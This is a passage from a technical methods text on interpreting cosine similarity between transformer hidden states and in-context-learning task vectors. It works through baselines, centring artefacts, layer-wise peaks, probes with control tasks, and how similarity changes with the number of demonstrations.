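Suppose the hidden state at the last separator is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of length 4 that all prompts share, one of length 1 for the task, and one of length 2 for the query. The reference vector contains only the shared part and the task part, because averaging over many queries has removed the query part. By Pythagoras, the hidden state has length √21 and the reference vector has length √17.

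If the prompt demonstrates the same task, the dot product is 16 + 1 = 17. If it demonstrates another task, with a perpendicular task part of its own, the dot product is only 16. A zero-shot prompt also gives 16, but its state is slightly shorter (√20) because it has no task part. The cosines are

$$\text{matched} = \frac{17}{\sqrt{17}\sqrt{21}} = 0.90, \qquad \text{mismatched} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{17}\sqrt{21}} = 0.85, \qquad \text{zero-shot} = \frac{16}{\sqrt{17}\sqrt{20}} = 0.87.$$

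A prompt with a different task has a lower cosine similarity to the reference task vector than a prompt with no task. The other task's component makes the hidden state longer without adding to the dot product, which lowers the cosine. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the model suppresses the reference task.

Removing the shared part from both vectors changes the cosines to 0.45, 0 and 0. The matched value is still well below 1 because the query part remains in the state. The table repeats the calculation for different lengths of the shared part, keeping the task and query parts the same. Its second column gives the cosine between two single prompts of different tasks, the closest equivalent of the Wikipedia measurements.

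| Length of shared part | Two prompts, different tasks | Matched | Mismatched | Zero-shot | Matched minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A shared part of length 1 gives a baseline close to Llama's and Mistral's, while length 4 gives one closer to Pythia's. The matched similarity is much higher with the longer shared part (0.90 versus 0.58), even though the states contain the same amount of task information.

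The last column is the task contrast, which is the matched similarity minus the mismatched similarity at the same layer and k. It is a large improvement on the raw cosine because a high baseline no longer counts as evidence for the task. But the shared part is still in the denominators of both cosines, so if it grows relative to everything else from one layer to another, the contrast shrinks even if the task part stays the same.

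Raw similarity can fall from one layer to another while the difference from random pairs grows. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied three-digit sums in Llama 3 8B. They compared prompts that share a subtask, such as 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both need 7 + 1 in the units place. At layer 15, same-subtask pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, against 0.72 for random pairs. By layer 24, these averages had fallen to 0.58 and 0.34, but the difference between them had doubled from 0.12 to 0.24.

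The difference is about one and a half standard deviations at both layers, because the standard deviation among random pairs also rose, from 0.08 to 0.15. The later layer therefore doesn't separate the subtasks twice as well. These figures come from feed-forward neurons that Baeumel and colleagues selected for distinguishing the subtasks, not from whole hidden states, so the differences are probably larger than they would be in the residual stream.

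### Baselines from other prompts

Random vectors are a poor baseline because their cosines are so close to zero that even unrelated prompts look similar by comparison. In d dimensions, these cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. The mismatched similarity of 0.85 is therefore 54 standard deviations above zero, and the cosine of 0.2 between unrelated Wikipedia prompts in Llama is 13 standard deviations above zero.

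Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the model's hidden states are a much harder test. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) revisits the claim that clusters of token representations are hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groupings. Random points with matching covariance but no linguistic structure came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the same separation.

Prompts for other tasks in the same format should be the main baseline. If they also have the same number of demonstrations, the comparison removes the effects of format, the final token, prompt length and the mere presence of demonstrations. Differences in vocabulary remain, since an English-to-French prompt contains French words and an antonym prompt doesn't.

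Comparing the matched and mismatched similarities can show that a profile contains no task information. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* examines a prompt format in which the states at the arrow were nearly identical across tasks and numbers of examples. In that format, both similarities would be close to 1 for every k.

The comparison can keep the reference fixed and vary the prompts, or keep the prompts fixed and vary the reference. Both methods give the same contrast when averaged over all pairs of tasks, but they can differ for a single task. If the reference for antonyms is close to every hidden state, only the comparison with a fixed reference corrects for this. The full table of tasks against references shows such cases.

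To control for vocabulary, we can keep a task's inputs and outputs but shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations. In an antonym task, if the similarity to the antonym vector stays equally high after shuffling, it doesn't depend on the pairing of words with their opposites. Opiełka and colleagues use a related corruption for activation patching, replacing the inputs so that "Hot → Cold, Big → Small" becomes "House → Cold, Eagle → Small".

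But shuffling removes only part of the task information. Shuffled English-to-French demonstrations still show that the answer should be a French word, and the model may well use that. Subtracting the shuffled similarity would then also remove some similarity that comes from the task. The control is even weaker when there are only two possible answers, as in sentiment classification, because about half of the demonstrations stay correct after a random shuffle.

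A zero-shot prompt, which runs the same query without demonstrations, controls for the query and the separator but not for the general effects of having demonstrations. In the worked example, the matched similarity exceeds the zero-shot similarity by 0.03 and the mismatched similarity by 0.05. The zero-shot baseline is most useful for checking whether the queries alone reveal the task. If country names bring the state closer to the capital vector than to the antonym vector at k = 0, the same bias probably contributes to the values at k = 4 and k = 8.

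### Centring, and the negative values it creates

Centring means subtracting the average hidden state over tasks before computing the cosine. Unlike subtracting one cosine from another, this also removes the shared component from the norms in the cosine's denominator. The average should come from the prompts used to build the references, with equal numbers from each task, and from the same layer as the vector it is subtracted from. For instance, if a fixed reference from layer 15 is compared with a state from layer 8, the layer 15 average is subtracted from the reference and the layer 8 average from the state. Using a separate average for each number of demonstrations k also removes what demonstrations have in common across tasks.

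The choice of tasks determines what centring removes. If all ten tasks take English words as input, centring removes whatever the vectors share for that reason. If six of the ten are translation tasks, the average contains much of what translation tasks have in common, so subtracting it makes the signal for those tasks look weaker.

Centring can also weaken the correlation between cosines and what they are meant to measure. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's states for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Across all groups, centring at layer 17 raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.30. Within each of three types of group, such as combinations of age and political party, it lowered the correlation, in one case from 0.46 to 0.38. The researchers kept the uncentred states because they needed to distinguish groups within a type.

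Subtracting the overall average also creates an arithmetical problem when there are only two tasks. If their average states are a and b, the overall average is (a + b)/2, so the centred states are (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. The cosine between these is exactly −1 whenever a and b differ. English to French and English to Spanish would therefore look like perfect opposites even if their raw states had a cosine of 0.99.

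With more tasks the effect is weaker. Let $v_1, \dots, v_T$ be the centred averages of T tasks. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

If all the centred averages have the same length, dividing the squared length of their sum by that length squared gives T plus the sum of T(T − 1) cosines. This total must be zero because the centred averages sum to zero, so the average cosine is −1/(T − 1), as Abrahao points out, whatever the model has learned. If the tasks are equally spaced, every pair has this value, which is −0.5 for three tasks, −0.11 for ten and −0.06 for eighteen. Abrahao had earlier treated such average cosines as evidence of a learned geometric structure, but dropped the claim because of this identity.

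The artefact also affects the contrast between individual prompts and references. The worked example gave 0.45 and 0 because it removed exactly the shared part. An average over real tasks contains a little of each task as well. If all the task parts are perpendicular and equally long, centring on that average gives:

| Tasks in the average | Matched | Mismatched | Task contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
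| 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.43 | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| Very many | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

A study with two tasks would report a contrast about 40% higher than a study with ten, even if their hidden states were identical. The negative mismatched values don't show that the model moves its hidden state away from other tasks. In this example, the zero-shot similarity stays at 0 for any number of tasks, so it can serve as a check. Another option is to compute the average from a separate set of tasks. With ten tasks in that set, the mismatched similarity would be about +0.04, and more tasks would bring it closer to zero.

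### Standardising the coordinates

Centring removes a coordinate's average but not its variation. Suppose one coordinate varies by about 10 between prompts for reasons unrelated to the task, while the coordinate that distinguishes two tasks varies by 1. After centring, two prompts, one from each task, might have the states (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

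Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still controlled the cosine after mean subtraction in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. They tested the corrections by checking how well cosines between words matched human similarity ratings. Standardising, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, gave the most consistent improvement, though not in the early layers of BERT. Removing the strongest principal components also helped in most cases, but the result depended heavily on how many they removed.

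Rescaling the coordinates changes a model's geometry, but in some models that geometry is already partly arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. For example, a user (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the items (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine between the two items is 0. Multiplying the items' first coordinate by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 leaves the dot products unchanged but raises the cosine between the items to 0.8. Under one common training objective, both versions score equally well.

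Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but derive the result only for linear models. Coordinates in a transformer can be rescaled less freely, because each layer normalises the state by its overall length, which changes when a single coordinate is rescaled. Standardising also makes small, noisy coordinates count as much as large, informative ones, so it seems best as a robustness check. If the task contrast changes substantially after standardising, or after dropping the three largest coordinates, a few coordinates probably produced much of the original result.

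### Identifying the task by the nearest reference

An alternative is to check whether the matched similarity is the highest. This means computing each hidden state's cosine with every task's reference vector, choosing the task with the highest value, and recording how often the choice is correct. With ten tasks, chance accuracy is 10%. The score doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so a matched similarity of 0.90 with a runner-up at 0.85 counts the same as 0.45 with a runner-up at 0. Accuracy at k = 0 should be close to chance among tasks with the same kind of input, unless the queries themselves contain information about the task.

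A shared part can still cause errors when the references contain it in different proportions. Suppose the reference for task A has a shared part of length 4 and a task part of length 1, while the reference for task B has the same shared part and a task part of length 3. After only a few demonstrations of B, a state might contain the shared part, a B part of length 1 and a query part of length 2. Its cosine is 0.85 with A's reference and 0.83 with B's, so the method picks A, although the state contains nothing specific to A. If the shared part is removed from the state and both references, the cosines become 0 and 0.45, and the method picks B.

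It therefore makes sense to centre the vectors before choosing the nearest reference. The negative values this creates matter less here because only the ranking counts. Once every state is closest to the right reference, accuracy stays at 100% however much the margin grows, so it helps to report the centred contrast as well, which still shows changes in the margin. The errors are also informative. For example, confusing French with Spanish translation suggests that the state contains the general task of translating but not yet the target language.

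## What the curve across layers shows

The contrast between matched and mismatched prompts shows that a profile depends on the task, but it doesn't explain the profile's shape. In almost any transformer, similarity to a fixed reference vector from layer 15 climbs until about layer 15 and then declines, simply because the vector came from that layer. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that the model builds up the task over 15 layers and then starts producing the answer.

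### A peak by construction

Take the hidden state at layer L as the reference and scale it to length 1. Suppose each later layer adds an update of length 0.5, perpendicular to everything already in the residual stream. After n more layers, the state has length √(1 + 0.25n), but its dot product with the reference is still 1, so

$$\cos(h_L, h_{L+n}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25\,n}}.$$

The cosine similarity is 0.89 after one layer, 0.71 after four and 0.50 after twelve, although the original vector is still wholly present. The state's projection onto the reference, which is the length of its component in that direction, stays at 1 throughout. The cosine falls only because the state grows in other directions.

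Plotting the projection next to the cosine helps distinguish dilution from deletion. If a later layer deleted the vector, both would drop to zero. Dilution may still affect the model, because each layer normalises its input. After twelve layers, the original vector therefore reaches the next layer at half its former size. Later layers could compensate with larger weights.

The similarity also falls towards earlier layers, because their states lack the updates that came in between. If every layer adds a perpendicular update of the same length and the token's embedding is negligible, the state after i layers has length √i. The cosine between layers i and j is then √(i/j), where i is the earlier one. For a 32-layer model, this gives:

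| Reference from | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Layer 16 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Layer 24 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

All 32 layers contribute equally in this example, yet each row peaks clearly at the layer its reference came from.

The peak remains after centring and after subtracting the mismatched similarity. Suppose that, after centring, each layer adds a task part of length 1 and a prompt-specific part of length 2, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The task then makes up a fifth of the state's squared length at every layer. With an averaged reference from layer 16, the matched similarity is 0.32 at layer 8, 0.45 at layer 16 and 0.32 at layer 32, which are the values in the table multiplied by 0.45. The mismatched similarity is zero at every layer,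 so the task contrast has the same peak. A same-layer reference gives 0.45 at every layer and so better reflects the constant share of task information.

### How much real layers change the state

Neighbouring layers of real models are often even more alike than in the first example. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) compared successive layers at the last token of reasoning problems in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*. The cosine between successive layers exceeded 0.95 in the later middle layers, which in one case ran from layer 23 to layer 28. When updates are perpendicular to the state, the cosines of successive steps multiply, so a reference from layer 23 would still have a similarity of at least 0.77 at layer 28.

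These were raw cosines, but a shared offset doesn't fully explain the resemblance. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) subtracted each layer's average state before comparing adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. The states were still fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, provide figures for 16 models. The average similarity between adjacent layers ranged from 0.86 in Pythia-160M to 0.99 in OLMo-2-7B and 13B. Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of passages. It ignores rotations, so it could be high even where the cosine is low. However, when they repeated the analysis with cosine similarity on seven models, they found the same overall pattern with somewhat lower similarities. (For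 perpendicular updates they derive a CKA of i/j, the square of the cosine in the table above.)

They also measured the size of the updates, which averaged 0.37 times the length of the resulting state in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and 0.18 times in Qwen3.5-27B (64 layers). If the updates were perpendicular and always had this relative size, the cosine between adjacent layers would be 0.93 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. Over twelve layers, it would fall to 0.41 in Llama but only to 0.82 in Qwen. A faster fall in one model's profile is therefore weak evidence that the model discards the task sooner.

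Much of this resemblance between layers requires no training. Gahtan and colleagues measure it with an effective depth, which is 1 if all layers have the same state and equals the number of layers if their states are unrelated. Perpendicular updates of equal size give a value just under 2, however many layers there are. The models with at least 7 billion parameters had effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. Across nine models, effective depth divided by the number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the trained network and one with random weights. Gahtan and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the layers do little, since even entirely different updates produce similar running sums.

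An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, is also an easy control for a similarity profile, because none of its layers can have learned any task. One can build the references and compute the whole grid in that copy. If the peak at L looks much the same there, the peak isn't evidence of in-context learning.

Real updates aren't perfectly perpendicular to the state, and their size varies with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) analysed Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Relative to the length of the state, the updates were fairly steady in size through the first half of the model, shrank sharply near the middle and grew again in the last few layers. The earliest updates pointed partly along the state. In the rest of the first half, they tended to point partly against it, which erases some of it. In the second half, they tended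 to point partly along it again.

This affects how fast the similarity falls. In the example with updates of length 0.5, an update with a cosine of −0.3 to the state lowers the similarity to 0.87 and the projection to 0.85. With a cosine of +0.3, the similarity is 0.92 and the projection grows to 1.15.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found similar trends on stories about family relations in most of the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models tested. Updates were nearly perpendicular to the hidden state in the middle layers, then became smaller and more aligned with it. In Phi-1, the alignment trend was reversed. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that perpendicular and positively aligned updates both make the state longer, which makes its direction harder for later layers to change.

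Cosine similarity to a fixed reference vector from the middle of such a model would probably rise steeply, stay level for many layers and drop near the output. The sizes of the updates would produce a similar curve even for a vector unrelated to the task. The curve therefore doesn't establish that a representation of the task forms in the middle layers, persists and is then replaced by the answer, although this may be what happens.

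### Perfect similarity before the first layer

Same-layer references avoid the peak at L, but their similarity is 1 before the first layer for every task, because the arrow embedding there is the same in every prompt and carries no task information.

This holds only if the model handles position inside attention. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each embedding, so the starting state also depends on the number of tokens before the arrow. That number could even reveal the task, for example if the French answers split into more tokens than the antonyms do.

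The high similarity persists beyond the first layer. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each layer adds a perpendicular, prompt-specific update of length 0.5. Averaging over many prompts cancels these updates, which leaves the embedding as the reference. Each prompt then has a similarity of 0.89 to this reference after one layer, 0.71 after four and 0.50 after twelve, although no layer has added any task information. A raw same-layer profile could be highest where the hidden states contain the least information about the task.

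The task contrast handles the point before the first layer correctly, since the matched and mismatched similarities are both 1 there. Centring doesn't work at that point, because subtracting the average from identical states leaves the zero vector, whose cosine is undefined. If rounding errors leave a tiny remainder, the code may return an arbitrary value, possibly close to 1. Centred profiles should therefore start after the first layer.

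### When later layers re-encode the task

A low cosine can also be misleading, because a layer can read the task from one direction of the residual stream and write it in another. If the layer leaves the original in place, the cosine with a reference from L falls but still reveals the task. If it also subtracts the original, the cosine drops to zero even though the task is still readable, as in the earlier example where a third coordinate separated capitals from translation.

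*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala et al., 2026) reports what may be a change of this kind, though for word order rather than an in-context task. The researchers gave sentences to a Greek version of Llama-3.1-8B, with relative clauses in either subject-verb-object order or the less common verb-subject-object order. Linear probes distinguished the two orders from the early layers onward and did best in the middle layers. Within roughly layers 5 to 19, a probe trained at one layer also worked at many others. But probes trained on layers 20 to 31, when applied to early layers, ranked the two kinds of sentence the wrong way round more often than chance. Around layer 22, most of the probe's coefficients changed sign.

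The late probe also classified nearly all early-layer states as subject-verb-object, including 99.3% of those with the other order. A shift in the average state between layers could produce that bias even if the encoding of word order stayed the same. The reversed ranking is better evidence of re-encoding, because a shift alone wouldn't cause it. However, the probes used only four summary statistics of the hidden states (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), so a sign change in these doesn't show that a direction in the residual stream reversed.

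Lawson and colleagues found a subtler sign of change when they trained a single sparse autoencoder on all layers of a model at once, so that one set of components described every layer. For a given token, many components were active at only one layer. They had expected a component to stay active once it switched on, because information persists in the residual stream. Evidently, whole states can stay similar from one layer to the next while some of their parts change, and the task could be one of those parts.

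### Probing each layer for the task

To find re-encoded task information, one can train a separate linear probe at each layer. With ten tasks, the probe learns a weight vector $w_t$ and an offset $b_t$ for each task t, and assigns a hidden state h to the task with the highest score $w_t \cdot h + b_t$. The probe can use whichever directions best separate the tasks at that layer, whereas the cosine compares h with a reference chosen in advance. Before the first layer, all the states are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the probe can do no better than chance (10%).

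Such flexibility makes accuracy on the training prompts meaningless. Fifty prompts for each of ten tasks give 500 states, and with 4,096 coordinates a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of 500 points perfectly, even a random one. Accuracy must therefore be measured on new prompts that are reasonably independent of the training set. In the procedure described earlier, prompts with 4 and 8 demonstrations share a query and their first four demonstrations, so they should go into the same part of the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes a similar precaution by dividing questions into five groups, so that no probe is tested on a state from a reasoning chain used to train it.

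Even on new prompts, a probe may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing this with a control task, in which the labels are random and only the probe itself can learn them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting score as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

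For in-context tasks, one could give each query word a random label from 1 to 10 and use the same words in the training and test prompts, with different demonstrations. If the probe gets 95% of the tasks right but also 90% of the random labels, it is good at memorising words and may have identified the tasks that way. If it gets only 15% of the labels right with the same task accuracy, memorising is a much less likely explanation. Giving every prompt its own random label would not work as a control, because any probe would score near chance on new prompts.

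A control task doesn't protect against confounds, such as a prompt format that differs between tasks. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using one benchmark for each type. At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate. After the researchers removed the effects of the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance.

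They conclude that the probes detected format. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the source also removes the type, and accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the probes detected format or reasoning. This design can't separate the two, which is reason enough to distrust the 100% accuracy. For in-context tasks, the single format and shared inputs recommended earlier avoid most of the problem.

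Probes can also help show what a task vector contains. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that predict sequences from a set of random processes. Their task vectors might encode which process generated the sequence, or only how often pairs of symbols occur together. Linear decoders could recover the identity of the process when there were few enough processes for the model's width, but the study found no significant encoding of the pair statistics.

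Together with the cosine, probes can distinguish several things that might happen to a task vector after layer L. For centred states, one would expect roughly the following at a later layer:

| After layer L | Cosine with the reference from L | Probe trained at the later layer | Probe trained at L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other updates dilute the vector | Falls gradually | Accurate | Mostly accurate |
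| A layer re-encodes the task | Near zero | Accurate | Near or below chance |
| A layer deletes the task | Near zero | Chance | Chance |

### Comparing every layer with every other

The layer-by-layer matrix described earlier, with one row for each reference layer, can show whether a peak simply comes from the choice of reference layer. If each row peaks at its own reference layer, as in the table for perpendicular updates, the peaks provide little information about the task.

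A peak that stays at one layer while the reference layer changes is more informative. Suppose again that, after centring, each layer adds a task part of length 1 and a prompt-specific part of length 2, but the task part stops growing after layer 15. Averaged references from layers 15, 20 and 24 are then the same vector. All three rows peak at layer 15 with a similarity of 0.45, which falls to 0.37 by layer 24. At layer 15, the component of the state along the final task direction is largest relative to the whole state. The peak doesn't show that layer 15 contributed most of the task part, since each of the first 15 layers contributed equally in this example.

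The hidden state at a given layer is the sum of the embedding and all updates up to that layer, so its projection onto the task vector is the sum of their projections. Plotting these projections separately shows which layers add to the state along the task vector, without including the total from earlier layers.

The matrix can also show blocks of layers that use similar directions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe for the model's preferences at many layers and compared the probes' weight vectors. Layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59 formed two loosely aligned groups. Within the later group, the cosine was at least 0.5 between any two layers and at least 0.8 between adjacent ones. When applied to the hidden states of all other layers, the probes transferred well from about layer 26 onward but poorly between early and late layers.

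Perpendicular updates alone would make similarity decline gradually, so a sharp boundary between two blocks of layers suggests that the encoding of the task changes there. Applying one layer's probe to another layer is a more direct test than comparing the probes' weights, because it uses the hidden states themselves and because probes with different weights can still make similar predictions. A change in the average hidden state between layers can push all the predictions towards one task, as may have happened in the Greek study, so it helps to centre each layer's hidden states before applying another layer's probe.

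*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks a concept's direction through the model and chooses which layer to study according to when that direction settles. The usual alternative is to try every layer and report the best probe, which confuses where the model stores a concept with where a probe can most easily recover it. For task vectors, a settled direction would appear in the matrix as a block of high similarity, though small updates late in the model could also produce such a block.

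### Separability and alignment with the answers

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed layer-by-layer studies of in-context learning, and it uses a different reference. (It is separate from the work of Yan and colleagues described earlier.) It covers classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. It examines whether the hidden states separate queries with different answers, and whether they do so in a direction that the model's output layer can use.

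The output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the vectors for "positive" and "negative", the model prefers "positive" when

$$(E_A - E_B) \cdot h > 0.$$

Suppose this label difference points along (1, 0), while positive reviews have the state (0, 1) and negative ones (0, −1). A probe could separate the reviews perfectly, but the model would give both labels the same score. If later layers turn the states into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the separation is no better, but the model now labels every review correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that accuracy can't exceed the best linear separation of the states. Accuracy reaches this limit if the best separating direction matches the label difference and no other token scores higher than both labels.

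To estimate separability at each layer, they trained a logistic classifier on half of the states and tested it on the other half. They measured alignment by the accuracy of the logit lens at each layer, and by the cosine between the label difference and each of the two directions in which the centred states vary most, keeping the larger absolute value. Other measures of alignment were how much of the variance lies along the label difference and how far apart the two groups of states are in that direction.

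The experiments covered Llama2-7B, 13B and 70B, Llama3-8B and 70B, and Gemma-2B and 7B, on six datasets for text classification and natural language inference. With eight demonstrations, separability rose quickly in the early layers of all seven models while alignment stayed low. Separability then levelled off and alignment rose sharply. Without demonstrations, the late rise in alignment was much weaker.

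Demonstrations greatly increased accuracy but made little difference to separability. In Llama3-8B, accuracy was 76.2% with eight demonstrations and 0.3% with none. Guessing between the labels would score far higher than 0.3%, so without demonstrations the model was mostly giving answers that weren't labels. Its hidden states still separated the queries fairly well. The demonstrations seem mainly to have helped the model output a distinction that was already present in its hidden states.

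Yang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 24 in steps of four. The two stages appeared at every value except 0. Between 4 and 24 demonstrations, separability barely changed. Alignment improved steadily over that range, while its curves across layers kept much the same shape. The states also became concentrated in fewer directions. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query improved alignment and accuracy further.

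Replacing the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#" weakened the late rise in alignment and lowered accuracy. In Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers, the original label "False" appeared among the tokens decoded from the main directions at layer 24 for one inference dataset, but the symbols did not appear until layer 45. The model apparently represented the ordinary answer well before the required symbol, and the two kept competing until the final layers.

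With ordinary labels, the transition layer varied widely between datasets. A label first appeared at layer 21 for film reviews, but only at layer 52 for classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Averaging over such datasets would make abrupt changes at different layers look like a gradual rise.

Switching off attention heads provides some causal evidence for the two stages. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads attend to whatever followed the current token earlier in the prompt, which here means the demonstrated labels. Switching off the top 10% of previous-token heads mainly reduced separability and lowered accuracy from 81% to 33%. Switching off the top 10% of induction heads mainly reduced alignment and lowered accuracy to 2.5%. Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79%.

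These alignment curves can't replace a profile of similarity to a task vector. The label difference distinguishes two answers within one task, whereas a task vector should be common to all queries of the task. A task vector with a large component along the label difference would push every review towards the same answer. If the output vectors are (1, 1) for "positive" and (1, −1) for "negative", the vector (3, 0) adds 3 to the score of both labels. That could be what a model without demonstrations needs, yet the vector is perpendicular to the label difference (0, 2). The logit lens could detect its effect, but the measures based on the label difference would miss it.

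Separability also means something different here. It refers to how well a state distinguishes positive from negative reviews, rather than sentiment classification from translation. A state could separate the reviews well but the tasks badly, or the reverse.

The output vectors also favour late layers, much as a reference from layer L favours layers near L. They come from the end of the model, where hidden states must align with them for the model to answer correctly. The much weaker rise without demonstrations shows that in-context learning contributes to the effect, but neither curve shows where the model represents the task before producing an answer. The method also needs a fixed set of one-token labels, so it doesn't directly apply to tasks such as naming capitals, where nearly every query has a different answer.

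## What the curve across numbers of examples shows

Suppose that at layer 15 the similarity between the hidden states and the task vector is 0.45 with one demonstration, 0.71 with four and 0.89 with sixteen. The model may represent the task more strongly as examples accumulate, but there are three other possible explanations. The part of the state that represents the task may stay equally strong but turn towards the task vector. Details of the particular examples may average out, which leaves the task as a larger share of the state. Or the similarity may rise only because the researchers built the task vector from prompts with about sixteen demonstrations.

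### Rising similarity from averaging alone

The demonstration "France → Paris" carries information about the task, but also about France. Suppose that demonstration i contributes the vector $t + e_i$ to the last separator, where t is the task part, with length 1, and $e_i$ is specific to that demonstration, with squared length s. If the model averages the contributions of k demonstrations, the centred hidden state is

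$$h = t + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i + u,$$

where u comes from the query and has squared length q. Assume that the vectors $e_i$ are perpendicular to each other, to t and to u, as independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Their average then has squared length $ks/k^2 = s/k$. The dot product of h with t is 1, so

$$\cos(t, h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s/k + q}}.$$

For s = 4, this gives:

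| Query variation | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| q = 1 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The first row contains the numbers from the opening example, even though the task part is the same at every k. In the second row, the similarity levels off at 0.71 even though the state contains the whole task part. A plateau below 1 therefore doesn't show that the model represents the task incompletely.

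Less noise may well help the model, since its later layers receive a cleaner version of the task, but this doesn't mean the task representation gets stronger.

The formula depends heavily on the independence assumption, which could fail if a prompt draws mostly on European countries or if earlier demonstrations affect how the model processes later ones. If the vectors $e_i$ within a prompt have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, the squared length of their average approaches s/4 instead of zero. With s = 4 and q = 0, the similarity then levels off at 0.71, as it does with independent examples and q = 1.

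Without centring, falling noise also raises the similarity to the wrong tasks. If all prompts share a part of length 4, as in the earlier worked example, the matched similarity rises from 0.90 at k = 1 to 0.99 at k = 16, and the mismatched similarity rises from 0.85 to 0.93. The task contrast barely changes, from 0.05 to 0.06. A raw curve that rises for every reference therefore suggests falling noise or some other change common to all tasks.

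### Measurements that separate the causes

The table below shows three ways to get centred similarities of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89 at k = 1, 4 and 16. In the first, the task part grows while the noise keeps a squared length of 4. In the second, only the noise changes. In the third, a state of length 1 with no noise turns towards the reference. Each cell gives the values for the three k in order.

| Cause | Projection onto the reference | Variance within the task | Cosine of the task's average state |
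|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger task part | 1, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Less noise | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Turning | 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.71, 0.89 |

The variance within the task is the average squared distance between a prompt's hidden state and the average state for that task and k. Like the other two measurements, it needs no further runs of the model. The cosine of the average state is useful here because it doesn't reflect the spread between prompts. If it stays near 1 while the average of the individual cosines rises, the direction of the average state hasn't changed.

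Real models will probably show a mixture. The projection may not rise in every model either, since Li and colleagues found that task vectors get shorter as k increases in some models. Yang and colleagues found that alignment with the label directions increases with k, but that alignment is a different quantity.

None of these measurements can distinguish a turn towards a stable task vector from mere closeness to the reference's own k. Suppose the average centred state for a task is (1, 0) at k = 1, (1, 0.5) at k = 4 and (1, 1) at k = 16. The cosines between these averages are:

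| Reference from | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| k = 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| k = 16 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

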